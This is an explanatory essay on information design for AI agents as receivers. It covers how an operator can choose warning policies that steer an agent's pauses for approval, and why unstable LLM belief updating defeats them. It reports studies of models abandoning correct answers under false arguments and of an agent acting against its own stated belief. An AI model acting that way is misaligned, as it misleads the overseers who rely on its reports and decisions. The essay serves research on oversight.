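# Robust information design for AI receivers whose update rules are unknown or unstable

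## What is information design, and what does it assume about the receiver?

Information design is a branch of economics that studies how one party, the sender, can influence the decisions of another, the receiver, by choosing what the receiver gets to know. The sender does not pay or threaten the receiver, or remove any of its options. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, a survey of the field, contrasts information design with the older theory of mechanism design, in which the designer chooses the rules of the game and takes what each player knows as given. An information designer instead chooses what the players know and leaves the rules unchanged. The usual applications concern people and institutions, such as a school deciding how coarse its grades should be or a regulator deciding how much to publish about the health of banks.

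The receiver can also be an AI system. An AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with some independence) acts on the information its operator gives it, such as task descriptions, tool results and warnings. That makes the operator a sender, who might want to apply the theory's results. Those results assume that the receiver revises its beliefs according to a precise rule, which language models do not reliably follow.

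Suppose an agent works through a queue of tasks, one in five of which is risky. Before each task, it pauses to ask a person for approval if it believes the probability of risk is at least 0.5, and otherwise goes ahead. Its operator wants it to pause as often as possible. The operator does not change the agent, but runs a checker that finds out whether each task is risky and can attach a warning. The operator has to decide when the checker should warn.

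### The model

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave the question its standard form. The state of the world is unknown (here, risky or safe), and both parties start with the same prior, the probability they give to each state (here, 0.2 for risky). The sender chooses a signaling policy, a rule giving the probability of each message in each state. It chooses the policy before learning the state and must follow it afterwards, a requirement called commitment. The receiver sees the policy. Chance then determines the state, the policy produces a message, and the receiver reads it, revises its belief and acts.

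The receiver revises by Bayes' rule:

P(risky | warning) = P(warning | risky) × P(risky) / P(warning)

The posterior is the belief held after the message. Bayes' rule requires the posteriors, each weighted by how often it occurs, to average to the prior. If a warning raises the agent's belief, then the absence of a warning has to lower it. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a spread of posteriors that meets this condition Bayes plausible, and they proved that this is the only constraint on the sender, because for any such spread, some policy produces it. The sender can therefore choose directly among spreads of belief rather than among messages.

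Write μ for the receiver's belief, μ₀ for the prior, and v(μ) for the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief μ and acts on it. Write τ(μ) for the probability that the receiver ends up at μ. The most the sender can get is

V(μ₀) = max Σ τ(μ) v(μ), over all τ with Σ τ(μ) μ = μ₀.

On a graph of v, a straight line can be drawn between the points at any two beliefs on either side of the prior. The line's height at the prior is the sender's payoff from splitting the prior into those two beliefs. The sender's highest possible payoff is the height, at the prior, of the smallest concave function that lies nowhere below v. Finding that function is called concavification. Kamenica traces the method to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who developed it in the 1960s for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which worried about what American negotiating behaviour might reveal about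 the American arsenal.

### The example solved

Give the operator a payoff of 1 for a pause and 0 otherwise. Three warning policies are worth comparing.

| The checker warns | Warnings, share of tasks | Belief after a warning | Belief without one | Pause rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | 100% | 0.2 | (never happens) | 0% |
| only when the task is risky | 20% | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| always when risky, 25% of the time when safe | 40% | 0.5 | 0 | 40% |

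A warning that always comes carries no information, so the agent's belief that a task is risky stays at 0.2 and it never pauses. If warnings are honest, the agent pauses on every risky task and no others. The third policy adds false alarms on a quarter of the safe tasks, so warnings come on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4 of tasks. The agent's belief after a warning is then 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, which is just enough to make it pause.

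No policy can produce pauses on more than 40% of tasks, because the receiver pauses only when its belief is at least 0.5, and its beliefs must average to the prior of 0.2 (0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4). Concavification gives the same answer. The function v is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from there on, so its concave envelope is 2μ up to 0.5, which equals 0.4 at the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow's example has the same structure, with a prosecutor who gets a judge to convict 60% of defendants when only 30% are guilty. *Non-Bayesian Information Design* (Lin, 2026) uses the same numbers as the pause example in a story about recommendation letters.

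The agent reasons correctly throughout. It knows about the false alarms and correctly believes that half of the tasks with warnings are risky. Yet if it counts a needless pause and an unapproved risky task as equally bad, it gains nothing from the warnings. It errs on 20% of tasks with them (the false alarms) and would err on 20% without them, so the operator gets the whole benefit of the checker.

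The optimal policy is also fragile. If the false-alarm rate rises from 25% to 26%, the agent's belief after a warning drops to 0.49, and the pause rate falls from 40% to zero because no message now brings the belief up to 0.5. An agent that reads the 25% policy correctly but ends up at 0.49 for some other reason never pauses either. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that, outside some special cases, an optimal policy leaves the receiver exactly indifferent between two actions whenever it leaves the receiver uncertain of the state. If the receiver strictly preferred the action the sender wants, the sender could add more false alarms and the receiver would still take that action. The model also assumes that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers.

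Lin points out that the sender's payoff jumps as the receiver's prior changes if the policy stays fixed, but changes smoothly if the sender uses the best policy for each prior. Suppose the agent's prior is 0.19, while the true rate of risky tasks is still 0.2. Under the 25% policy, its belief that a task is risky reaches only 0.48 after a warning, so it never pauses. An operator that knew the prior was 0.19 could cut the false-alarm rate to about 23.5% and still get pauses on almost 39% of tasks. A sender that knows how a receiver is slightly unusual therefore loses very little, and nearly all of the damage comes from not knowing. Even without that knowledge, the sender can leave a safety margin by sending fewer false alarms, though it then gets fewer pauses. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) studies receivers that choose well but not perfectly, and proves that under natural assumptions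 one adjusted policy secures almost the classic optimum, whichever nearly optimal response the receiver makes.

### What the 40% rests on

Five things have to hold for the operator to get its 40%.

1. The sender knows the receiver's prior. A gap of 0.01 was enough to break the policy above.
2. The sender knows the receiver's goals. The threshold of 0.5 comes from weighing the two kinds of error equally. If the agent minds a needless pause just 5% more than an unapproved risky task, its threshold is about 0.51 and it never pauses.
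3. The receiver knows the policy and believes that the sender will stick to it. An agent that suspects a false-alarm rate of 30% ends at 0.45. One that suspects the operator of warning about everything stays at 0.2, and the suspicion is reasonable, since an operator that wants pauses and has just learned that a task is safe would like to warn anyway.
4. The receiver has no other information. Say the agent also reads the task and judges its risk correctly 60% of the time, with errors unrelated to the checker's false alarms. After a warning its own judgment moves it to 0.6 or to 0.4, equally often. It pauses on half of the warnings, and the pause rate falls to 20%, which honest warnings would have achieved.
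5. The receiver updates by Bayes' rule and acts on the result. This also makes wording irrelevant. As Lin puts the assumption, only the correlation between message and state matters.

The third assumption, that the sender can commit, looks like the strongest, and Kamenica and Gentzkow defend it. Some institutions do support commitment. Medical journals require researchers to register a trial before it enrols anyone, and schools publish grading policies. Where the sender cannot commit, the model still gives an upper bound on what the sender could gain from communicating in any other way. An operator is arguably better placed to commit than most senders, since a checker is software with a false-alarm rate written into it, but the operator still has to get the agent to believe that rate.

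Economists have often relaxed the first four assumptions. Kamenica describes models in which the receiver has private information about the state or its own preferences, starts from a different prior, or can pay to learn more. In another model, the sender does not know the prior and plans for the worst case. The receivers in this literature still apply Bayes' rule. de Clippel and Zhang (2020) drop that assumption too in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, and describe a range of receivers between two extremes. A stubborn receiver never changes its belief, so in the example it would never pause. A gullible receiver adopts whatever belief the sender suggests, so it would pause every time.

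For an AI receiver, the fifth assumption is also the hardest to satisfy, because an operator cannot write the update itself into the agent's instructions. The operator can write in the prior, the loss from each error and the false-alarm rate, and can limit what else the agent sees.

### What counts as a language model's belief

All of this treats "the agent's belief is 0.49" as a plain fact, but it is not obvious what that fact would be for a language model. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that it is at least plausible that these models have degrees of confidence, but that the evidence so far is inconclusive. They add that the usual ways of measuring degrees of confidence might be unreliable even if the models have them. In practice, researchers use "belief" for three different quantities.

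The simplest is a stated probability: ask the model how likely it is that the task is risky, and take the number it gives.

Another is a token probability. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so a researcher with access to those numbers can see how much probability an answer gets. That probability depends heavily on the preceding text, so it means little unless the context is given with it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets and scored them in different contexts. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers also changed, so no simple rescaling would reconcile the two sets of scores.

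The third sense of belief is the one implied by a model's choices. A researcher can offer the model the same task under different stakes, note where it switches from going ahead to pausing, and calculate the probability that would make the switch sensible. This sense is closest to the theory, where a belief matters only through the action it leads to. But choices reflect goals as well as beliefs, and the researcher has to separate the two.

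*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares models' stated probabilities with their choices without assuming anything about the models' goals. If a stated probability captures everything the model knows about the truth, the model's action should not help predict the truth once that probability is known. The action did add information in all sixteen pairings of four models with four medical diagnosis tasks. Adding it to the stated probability cut the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, but by only about 5% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort.

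In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases, in kidney disease screening, the hidden-role game Werewolf and forecasting social science experiments. They tested whether one hidden number per case could predict all the answers, and for capable models it did so rather well. In the best of these models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the hidden number's predictive power, which helps an operator who can only learn a model's beliefs by asking.

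Two other results from Smolin and Wilder complicate any policy designed around a threshold of 0.5. Weaker models' thresholds shifted depending on whether the same decision was presented as a bet, a pair of error costs or an explicit cutoff, though the strongest model's barely moved. Beliefs also varied between runs. When two models reasoned about a case several times and gave a probability each time, about half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences in the line of reasoning. If an agent's belief after a warning varies evenly around 0.5 between runs, it falls below the threshold about half of the time, and the 40% drops to 20%.

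A model may hold a correct belief and still not act on it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.5 the relevant probabilities and asked it only to pick the better option under stated costs. It did so reliably with its reasoning mode on, but with reasoning off its choices matched the probabilities only 87% to 90% of the time. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, navigate a grid, and describe three cases in which it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. Three cases can't establish how often this happens, but they show a kind of failure that a stated probability would not reveal. An operator that wants pauses should care most about the belief implied by the model's choices, and treat the stated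 probability as a convenient proxy whose quality depends on the model.

### Average rates and worst-case guarantees

The 40% is an average over tasks for one known receiver. When the receiver is uncertain, two different figures can describe how well a policy works. One is the average success rate over the receivers that someone has tested or expects to meet. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) reports results of this type, scoring language models as persuaders by the mean shift they produce in the stance of one fixed receiver, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

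A worst-case guarantee starts from a stated set of possible receivers and gives the payoff that the sender gets from the least favourable of them:

guarantee of a policy = min, over receivers r in the set, of the sender's payoff against r

*Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) uses this standard, with a set containing every response within a fixed margin of the receiver's best one. A sender can also aim for low regret, which is the payoff it loses by not knowing the receiver. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) compares the two criteria for a sender that knows the receiver's goals only approximately.

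The average and guaranteed pause rates can differ widely. If nine of ten versions of the agent reach 0.5 after a warning under the 25% policy and the tenth reaches 0.49, the average pause rate is 36%, which looks like a small loss, but the guaranteed rate is zero because the tenth version never pauses. If all ten versions take an honest warning at close to face value, the average rate under honest warnings is only 20%, but that rate is also guaranteed. Which rate matters depends on which versions the operator will run. An operator running all ten side by side might reasonably prefer the 36% average, but one about to replace the current version with a new one, without knowing which of the ten it resembles, could end up with an agent that never asks for approval.

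## Do language models revise their beliefs by any fixed rule?

A worst-case guarantee requires a specified set of receivers, and for an AI that set depends on how the model updates its beliefs on new evidence. An operator can design for a receiver that violates Bayes' rule, as long as it always does so in the same way.

If the agent in the pause example moves only half as far as it should in log odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that a task is risky and the probability that it is safe), the 25% policy no longer works. The prior odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Under that policy, a warning is four times as likely for a risky task as for a safe one, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 4 and brings the belief to 0.5. This agent multiplies them by only √4 = 2, ends at a belief of 1/3 and never pauses. An operator that knows this can cut the false-alarm rate to 6.25%. A warning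 is then sixteen times as likely for a risky task, so the agent multiplies its odds by √16 = 4 and pauses on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0625 = 25% of tasks. That is well below the 40% the operator would get from an agent that follows Bayes' rule, but better than the 20% from honest warnings.

The repair works because this agent's belief is a fixed function of the Bayesian posterior, known as a distortion function. No such function exists if the belief also depends on things that leave the Bayesian posterior unchanged, such as the layout of the evidence or the phrasing of a question. Even where a function exists, it may change in the next version of the model. Researchers have varied layout, phrasing and model version, though seldom in the same experiment. Some evidence also suggests that a model has no single built-in rule. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion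 Games* (2026) reports that large models are roughly Bayesian by default, but follow other named update rules quite accurately when the prompt spells them out.

### The form of the evidence

Coin tosses make a good test because Bayes' rule gives an exact answer. An observer that starts with no preference among the coin's possible biases and sees k heads in n tosses should assign heads a probability of (k + 1) / (n + 2) on the next toss. The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so a full record of 64 tosses and a one-line summary of how many were heads are the same evidence. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave both forms to nine open-weight (downloadable) models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, then showed the models more tosses.

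A belief has a content, which is what it predicts now, and a weight, which is how many new observations that prediction is worth. Under a uniform prior, one head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give a prediction of 0.5. One more head raises the first prediction to 0.6 but the second only to 0.51, because the second has more weight.

To measure weight, Li and colleagues vary π, the proportion of heads in the old evidence, and κ, the proportion of heads in m new tosses. They then fit a line to the model's final prediction:

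p = c + aπ + Sκ

The slope a measures how much influence the old evidence keeps, and S measures how strongly the new evidence counts. The weight is

w = m · a / S

For the Bayesian observer, a = n / (n + m + 2) and S = m / (n + m + 2), where the 2 comes from its initial uncertainty about the coin. Dividing a by S gives n / m, so w = n. For example, a belief based on 64 tosses has w = 64, and with 16 new tosses, a is 0.78 and S is 0.20. Because w is a ratio, it doesn't change if a model squeezes all its probabilities towards the middle.

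When answering directly, none of the nine models reliably gave 64 observations a weight near 64. The weights ranged from 20 to 53 when the observations were presented as a record and from 9 to 151 when they were presented as a summary. The weight also depended on whether Li and colleagues asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses or how probable heads was on the next one. A Bayesian observer would answer both questions from the same belief. The table gives the weights for five models from the Qwen family.

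| Model | Next hundred tosses: record | Next hundred tosses: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian observer | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

No single correction would fix these weights, because they vary with both the question and the model. Qwen3-32B gives a summary five times the weight of the record under one question and slightly less weight than the record under the other. Under one of the two questions, Qwen3-235B gives the summary three times the record's weight, while Qwen3.5-397B gives it less than half the record's weight.

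Li and colleagues also made a simpler comparison, without regression. They took cases where a record and a summary had led a model to estimates within 0.02 of each other, and added the same sixteen tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran locally, the estimate then moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary. An operator that checked only the estimates before the new tosses would not have seen this difference.

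A line break can change how strongly a model responds to new evidence. When sixteen new tosses began on a new line, Llama-3.1-8B's prediction for the next toss responded to them with a slope of 0.36, above the Bayesian slope of 0.20. When the same tosses continued the line of the old record, the slope was zero.

Li and colleagues suggest that these models store an answer but no count of the evidence for it, and recompute its weight from the text each time. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by hiding the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record from the later positions in the text. The model had already processed the remaining tosses with the hidden ones in view, so a stored count could have survived. The belief kept only 34% of its content and 29% of its weight. They also wrote a belief directly into the activations (the internal numbers) of two 8-billion-parameter models. The models gave the intended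 answer, but sixteen new tosses removed most of the effect, while a passage about a library left it in place. The effect of the same intervention lasted in Qwen3.8-27B, so this result does not hold for every model.

On this account, writing the counts down should restore the weight, and it did when three of the models reasoned before answering. They wrote out the old and new counts and added them, and 64 observations in either form then carried the weight of 58 to 67. The answers followed the written count even when it was wrong. Qwen3.8-27B answered from its own miscount in 179 of the 183 cases where the miscount and the correct count led to different answers.

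The proprietary models' weights were mostly closer to 64. Gemini 4 Argon, with reasoning switched off, gave both the record and the summary a weight of 58 to 64, and Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning cannot be switched off, gave both 66. GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning off, gave the record 67 to 72 and the summary 39 to 49. The form of the evidence can therefore still matter in a recent frontier model. It mattered more for GPT-6 Sol than for the three largest open models, which gave the two forms almost equal weight when asked about the next toss.

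The weight an agent gives its prior matters to an operator whenever the agent learns from experience. Suppose the agent's prior of 0.2 that a task is risky rests on 64 past tasks, and only one of the next sixteen is risky. If the agent reads a full record of the past tasks and weighs them as Qwen3-32B does, they count as 24 observations. Its prior then falls to about 0.145, and it still pauses at false-alarm rates up to 17%. If it reads a summary instead, the same tasks count as 128 observations, its prior falls only to about 0.185, and it pauses at rates up to 23%. An operator that set the rate at 23% for an agent with a summarized memory, and then gave it the full record instead, would get no pauses.

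### Evidence from a source

Li and colleagues also told models that a source had reported the coin's probability of heads, and that the source had been right 95% or 55% of the time. Such a report can't be counted like a toss, and the right update depends on what the model assumes about the source when it is wrong. Even with reasoning, the models did not settle on one assumption. In 54% of its answers after new tosses, Qwen3.8-27B used only the tosses. It mixed the tosses and the report according to the source's accuracy in 21%, and worked out the probability that the source was right in 18%. Qwen3-32B most often worked out that probability.

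The operator's announced false-alarm rate raises the same difficulty, because the agent has to decide how much to trust that rate after seeing whether the warnings were correct. Reasoning removes arithmetic errors, but it cannot determine which assumption to make when the problem doesn't specify one.

How a message refers to its source also matters. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) used 240 pairs of an image caption and a statement about the scene. Each pair came with one sentence that makes the statement more likely and one that makes it less likely. (For instance, wet ground suggests rain, but less strongly if there is a water-splashing festival nearby.) Models estimated the statement's probability before and after reading one of these sentences, which began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Jhang tested 15 combinations of model, settings and access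 method.

All 15 models moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points when the sentence was presented as something learned. Attributing it to "someone" reduced the movement in 13 of them, by 2 to 9 points. Discounting hearsay is reasonable because it is often wrong, and an operator could plan around a constant discount.

The discount for hearsay varied, though, with the model and the direction of the evidence. The small open model OLMo-2-7B raised its probability by 14.4 points when told it had "learned" a supporting sentence, but by only 4.7 when the same sentence came from "someone". Opposing sentences lowered its probability by about 26 points either way. GPT-6.1 Sol discounted supporting hearsay only slightly, from 25.9 points to 23.3, but discounted opposing hearsay by a third, from 24.7 points to 16.5. If the pause agent behaved like OLMo-2, a second-hand warning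 would have about a third of its normal effect. If it behaved like GPT-6.1 Sol, the warning would keep most of its effect, but second-hand reassurance would be less convincing.

Updates in the wrong direction also became more common with hearsay, rising from 16% to 22% of cases for OLMo-2. Simply discounting hearsay would make updates smaller but would not reverse them. Jhang treats the split between supporting and opposing sentences as exploratory. The test data give only the correct direction of each update, so the experiment can't show which model's discount is closer to the right size.

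### How the researcher asks

Jhang also compared two ways of asking for the probability, one that asks for a single number and one that asks for five candidate numbers with weights and takes their weighted average. Single answers cluster near the ends of the scale. For OLMo-2, 42% of them were at most 5% or at least 95%, compared with 5% when it gave five candidates. An answer that is already 100% can't increase, so the second method might look like a better way to measure revision.

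But the second method also changed the updates. OLMo-2's average movement in the right direction fell from 20 points to 6.3, Qwen3-8B's from 18.6 to 10.7, and GPT-6.1 Sol's only from 25.3 to 22.8. In the two smaller models, many sentences that had left the answer unchanged under the first method now moved it, some in the wrong direction. The share of moves in the wrong direction rose from 17% to about 40% in OLMo-2. Multiplying the answers by a constant could not convert one set of updates into the other.

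Asking a model how confident it is can change what it does next. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to talk six models out of correct yes-or-no answers. They measured robustness as the share of questions on which the model did not switch from a right answer to a wrong one within four rounds of argument. Asking GPT-4o-mini for a confidence score with each answer lowered its robustness by an average of 19 points. The same request raised Mistral 7B's robustness on general-knowledge questions by 36 points. An operator that asks its agent for probabilities to check that the policy is working may therefore change how the agent behaves.

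Whether the model ran locally or through a commercial service made much less difference. Jhang tested Qwen3-8B both ways on the same 120 pairs. The average movement was 18.9 points locally and 18.7 through the service. The loss from asking for five candidates was 6.7 points locally and 9.0 through the service, and the loss from hearsay was 1.7 and 3.8. These losses differed by about two points between the two setups, which is not much given that the uncertainty on the hearsay effect was more than 1.5 points in each direction.

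### Evidence from an opponent's moves

All of these tests present the evidence in words or numbers. In a strategic setting, the receiver must instead infer what another player's action reveals, as the theory of persuasion also requires. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, had Llama-3.1-70B play two-player poker and asked it what cards its opponent might hold. They compared 1,084 of its answers with two Bayesian references, one that used only the visible cards and one that also used the opponent's actions.

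The model's beliefs were slightly closer to the reference that ignored the actions. It gave weak hands ("trash") a probability of 17%, while the reference gave them 66%. Its updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was about 0.06. Ilanyan and Jain describe the updates as nearly the same size regardless of how strong the evidence was.

A fixed-size update is worse for information design than one that is too small or too large but still varies with the strength of the evidence. In the pause example, the operator can control only the strength of its warnings, which it does by setting the false-alarm rate. Lowering that rate from 25% to 6.25% compensates for an agent that updates half as far as it should, but has no effect on an agent that updates by the same amount after every warning. If one warning is enough to make that second agent pause,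 the best policy would be to warn about everything; otherwise, no policy would work.

The poker result calls for some caution because the second reference depends on an assumed strategy for the opponent. A player that assumed a different strategy would reach different beliefs without reasoning badly. Llama-3.1-70B also dates from 2024. But a correlation near zero is hard to explain by a disagreement about strategy alone.

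### Do larger models come closer to Bayes' rule?

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that they do. They built short texts in which a speaker might name one of two favourites, say William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and added a piece of evidence such as a preference for reading "social observers". From the probabilities that a model gives to the words, they calculated two quantities for each pair of candidates c₁ and c₂ and each piece of evidence x:

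expected update = log [ P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂) ]

observed update = log [ P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x) ] − log [ P(c₁) / P(c₂) ]

Bayes' rule makes the two equal. The Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between them over 6,460 combinations. It rose from 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Across all the models, its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.906.

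Li and colleagues found no such trend. The weight that models gave to 64 observations was off by an average factor of 2.1 both in models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and in those with 27 to 32 billion, and by an average factor of 2.5 in those with 122 to 397 billion.

The two results are compatible because the measures detect different failures. A correlation does not depend on scale, so the agent that always moves half as far as it should, in log odds, would have a perfect coherence coefficient of 1, and under the 25% policy it would never pause. Imran and colleagues found that every model under-updated. The slope of observed on expected updates, which should be 1, was at most 0.48 in the models for which they report it.

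The coefficient also measures only whether a model is consistent with itself. The expected update comes from the probability the model assigns to the evidence under each candidate, so a model can be coherent even when those probabilities are badly wrong. Li and colleagues compare models with an outside standard, the true number of tosses, and vary the form in which the evidence comes. A model could follow its own likelihoods within each form and still weigh the forms differently. Imran and colleagues also tested only models of up to 14 billion parameters, without the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, while Li and colleagues tested finished chat models.

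An operator would want both a high correlation and a constant slope, which together would amount to a distortion function. In Imran and colleagues' data, however, the slope was smaller when the evidence was a less likely piece of text, and the correlation of 0.74 leaves nearly half of the variation in the updates unexplained.

Small models' behavior is not much help in predicting that of large ones either. Before running their 27- to 32-billion-parameter models, Li and colleagues wrote down seven predictions based on the smaller ones. The predictions about which factors would change a belief's weight held in five of six cases, but those about how the weight would depend on these factors held in only three of the eight cases that they could evaluate. Huang and colleagues found that resistance to false arguments in the Qwen 2.5 family fell from 49% in the 7-billion-parameter model to 33% in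 the 72-billion-parameter one.

### New versions and fine-tuning

Different models given the same evidence tend to update in the same direction but by different amounts. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), GPT 5.2, a Gemma model and a Llama model all reproduced the broad pattern of how people's beliefs shift after they read news headlines. GPT 5.2's shifts were closest in size to the human ones, while Gemma's were too small. An operator that upgrades its agent needs to know whether two versions of the same model can differ this much.

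The clearest of the few direct tests is *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025), which gave several OpenAI models a task that economists have long used on people. A random draw with known odds selects one of two cages, which hold balls of two kinds in different proportions. The subject sees a few balls from the selected cage and has to say which cage it was. Efficiency is the subject's chance of being right as a fraction of the chance that Bayes' rule would give. GPT-3.5 was 12% less efficient than people in one version of the task and 22% less in another. GPT-4 was about level with people, GPT-4o was slightly ahead, and o1 was close to 100% efficient.

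The type of error changed along with the score. Mu and colleagues concluded from the models' written explanations that GPT-3.5 often ignored the prior odds, that GPT-4 generally knew Bayes' rule but made algebra mistakes, and that GPT-4o mostly got it right. This is progress towards Bayes' rule, but it would break a policy tuned to the first model. An agent that ignores the prior treats risky and safe as equally likely before the warning, so even an uninformative warning leaves its probability of risk at 0.5, and it pauses. Its operator could get a pause on every task by warning about all of them. After an upgrade to a version that applies Bayes' rule, the same policy would produce no pauses.

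That series ended in 2024, and the later comparisons are less clean. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested how models respond to a cue that opposes their answer to a moral question. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 withdrew about the same amount of probability from their previous answer (28 and 29 points), but GPT-4o moved only 3 of those points to the answer the cue favoured, while GPT-5.4 moved 10.

Newer models do not always revise their beliefs better than older ones. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models a conclusion followed by facts that should strengthen or overturn it, and compared their accuracy when the new fact agreed with their current answer and when it did not. The accuracy gap was 0.94 for GPT-5.1, which correctly changed a "yes" to a "no" in only 3.5% of cases. It was 0.67 for the older and smaller GPT-5-mini and 0.08 for Gemma-4-12B. On another type of problem in the same benchmark, the gap shrank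 to 0.25 for GPT-5.1 and almost zero for GPT-5-mini. Sometimes a model correctly labelled the new fact as weakening the conclusion but failed to change its answer in the same reply.

In the coin experiment, Qwen3-32B gave a source's report of the probability of heads as much weight as 77 observations, while the later Qwen3.8-27B gave it as much weight as 11. The two models are similar in size but have different architectures. Most of this evidence is confounded in the same way, because the versions differ in size or design as well as in date. An operator would need a study that follows one commercial model through its routine updates and tests it on the same belief-updating tasks each time, and nobody seems to have done one.

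Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on examples of a particular behaviour, is easier to study because the researcher controls it. Huang and colleagues collected questions on which each of their six models had given in to a false argument. They then used 400 of each model's own failures to train it to recognise the rhetorical tactic and keep its answer. The table gives robustness on other questions before training, after training, and with a system prompt that told the model to keep correct answers.

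| Model | Untreated | With the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 95% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 36% | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33% | 60% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13% | 39% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9% | 25% | 12% |

The same approach nearly solved the problem in one model and did almost nothing in another. The training method may explain part of the difference, since Huang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service and the open models with QLoRA, a less demanding technique that trains a small set of added parameters. But Mistral and Llama both used QLoRA and still ended 65 points apart. The gain could also be fragile, as Mistral's 79% fell to 51% when the researchers asked for confidence scores as well.

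A high robustness score on this test doesn't show that a model updates well, because every argument in the test was for a false answer. A model that had learned to spot bad arguments would get the same score as one that had stopped responding to arguments at all. The second model would be the stubborn receiver that de Clippel and Zhang describe, and it would also ignore the checker's warnings.

Fine-tuning can also weaken the link between a belief and the decisions that should depend on it. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, studied this in small networks trained to track the hidden state of a simple random process. They then trained the networks to choose actions, with a reward that depended on only part of that state. After training on example answers, the networks still held a belief about the rest of the state, and a simple readout recovered the more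 visible part of that belief 98% as well as before. But the networks' decisions were only 15% as sensitive to it as they had been.

Another form of training reached the same reward without the damage. It was reinforcement learning with an anchor, a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities. In its ideal solution, the new probability of an action is proportional to

(original probability of the action) × exp(expected reward / β)

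where β is the strength of the anchor. Two actions with equal expected reward get the same multiplier, so the balance between them stays where the original model put it, along with any belief that balance depended on. Without the anchor nothing holds it there, and the paper notes that most current training recipes set β to zero. A few open language models showed the same pattern. An operator that reads its agent's beliefs from the inside, or asks for them, could therefore find them unchanged after a fine-tune that had stopped the agent from acting on them.

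### Noise around a rule, or a different rule

Variation counts as noise if it averages out over repeated trials with the same model, evidence and question. In Li and colleagues' study, small rewordings of a coin record that left the evidence and question unchanged moved the three smallest models' estimates by 0.7 to 5.1 points out of 100. The gap between Jhang's local and remote copies of Qwen3-8B was similar in size. So was the effect of setting Gemini 3.8 Flash to high rather than low reasoning effort, which changed its average updates by less than four points.

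A safety margin can absorb noise of this size. If the agent's belief after a warning always stays within 5 points of its usual value, the operator can aim for a belief of 0.55 instead of 0.5 by lowering the false-alarm rate from 25% to about 20%. The pause rate then falls from 40% to 36%.

The effects of evidence format, the question and the source's wording are large and systematic enough to count as part of the update rule. A distortion function of the Bayesian posterior cannot describe them, because these factors change the model's belief while the posterior stays the same. The operator can at least control them. An operator that always sends warnings in the same words and format, and never changes the question, may well face something close to a fixed rule, though it would have to measure that rule for its own agent. A fine-tune or a new version replaces the rule, and often someone other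 than the operator decides when that happens.

A model that switches between rules from one run to the next is the hardest case to recognise. Qwen3-235B read a summary of 64 tosses, then 16 new tosses, and was asked about the next hundred. In 74% of its answers, it repeated the old proportion unchanged. The other answers used the new tosses in various ways, so the average weight it gave the summary, equivalent to 100 observations, describes neither group.

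A pause agent that ignores a third of its warnings in this way and applies Bayes' rule to the others would pause on two thirds of the warnings, or 27% of tasks. It would do so even though its average belief after a warning is 0.4, which is too low to trigger a pause. Aiming for 0.55 would only reduce the number of pauses, because in the runs where the agent ignores a warning, it would ignore a stronger one too. To distinguish this agent from one whose belief after a warning is always 0.4, the operator has to repeat the same warning many times and look at the spread of the answers as well as their mean.

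## What can a sender guarantee when the update rule is unknown?

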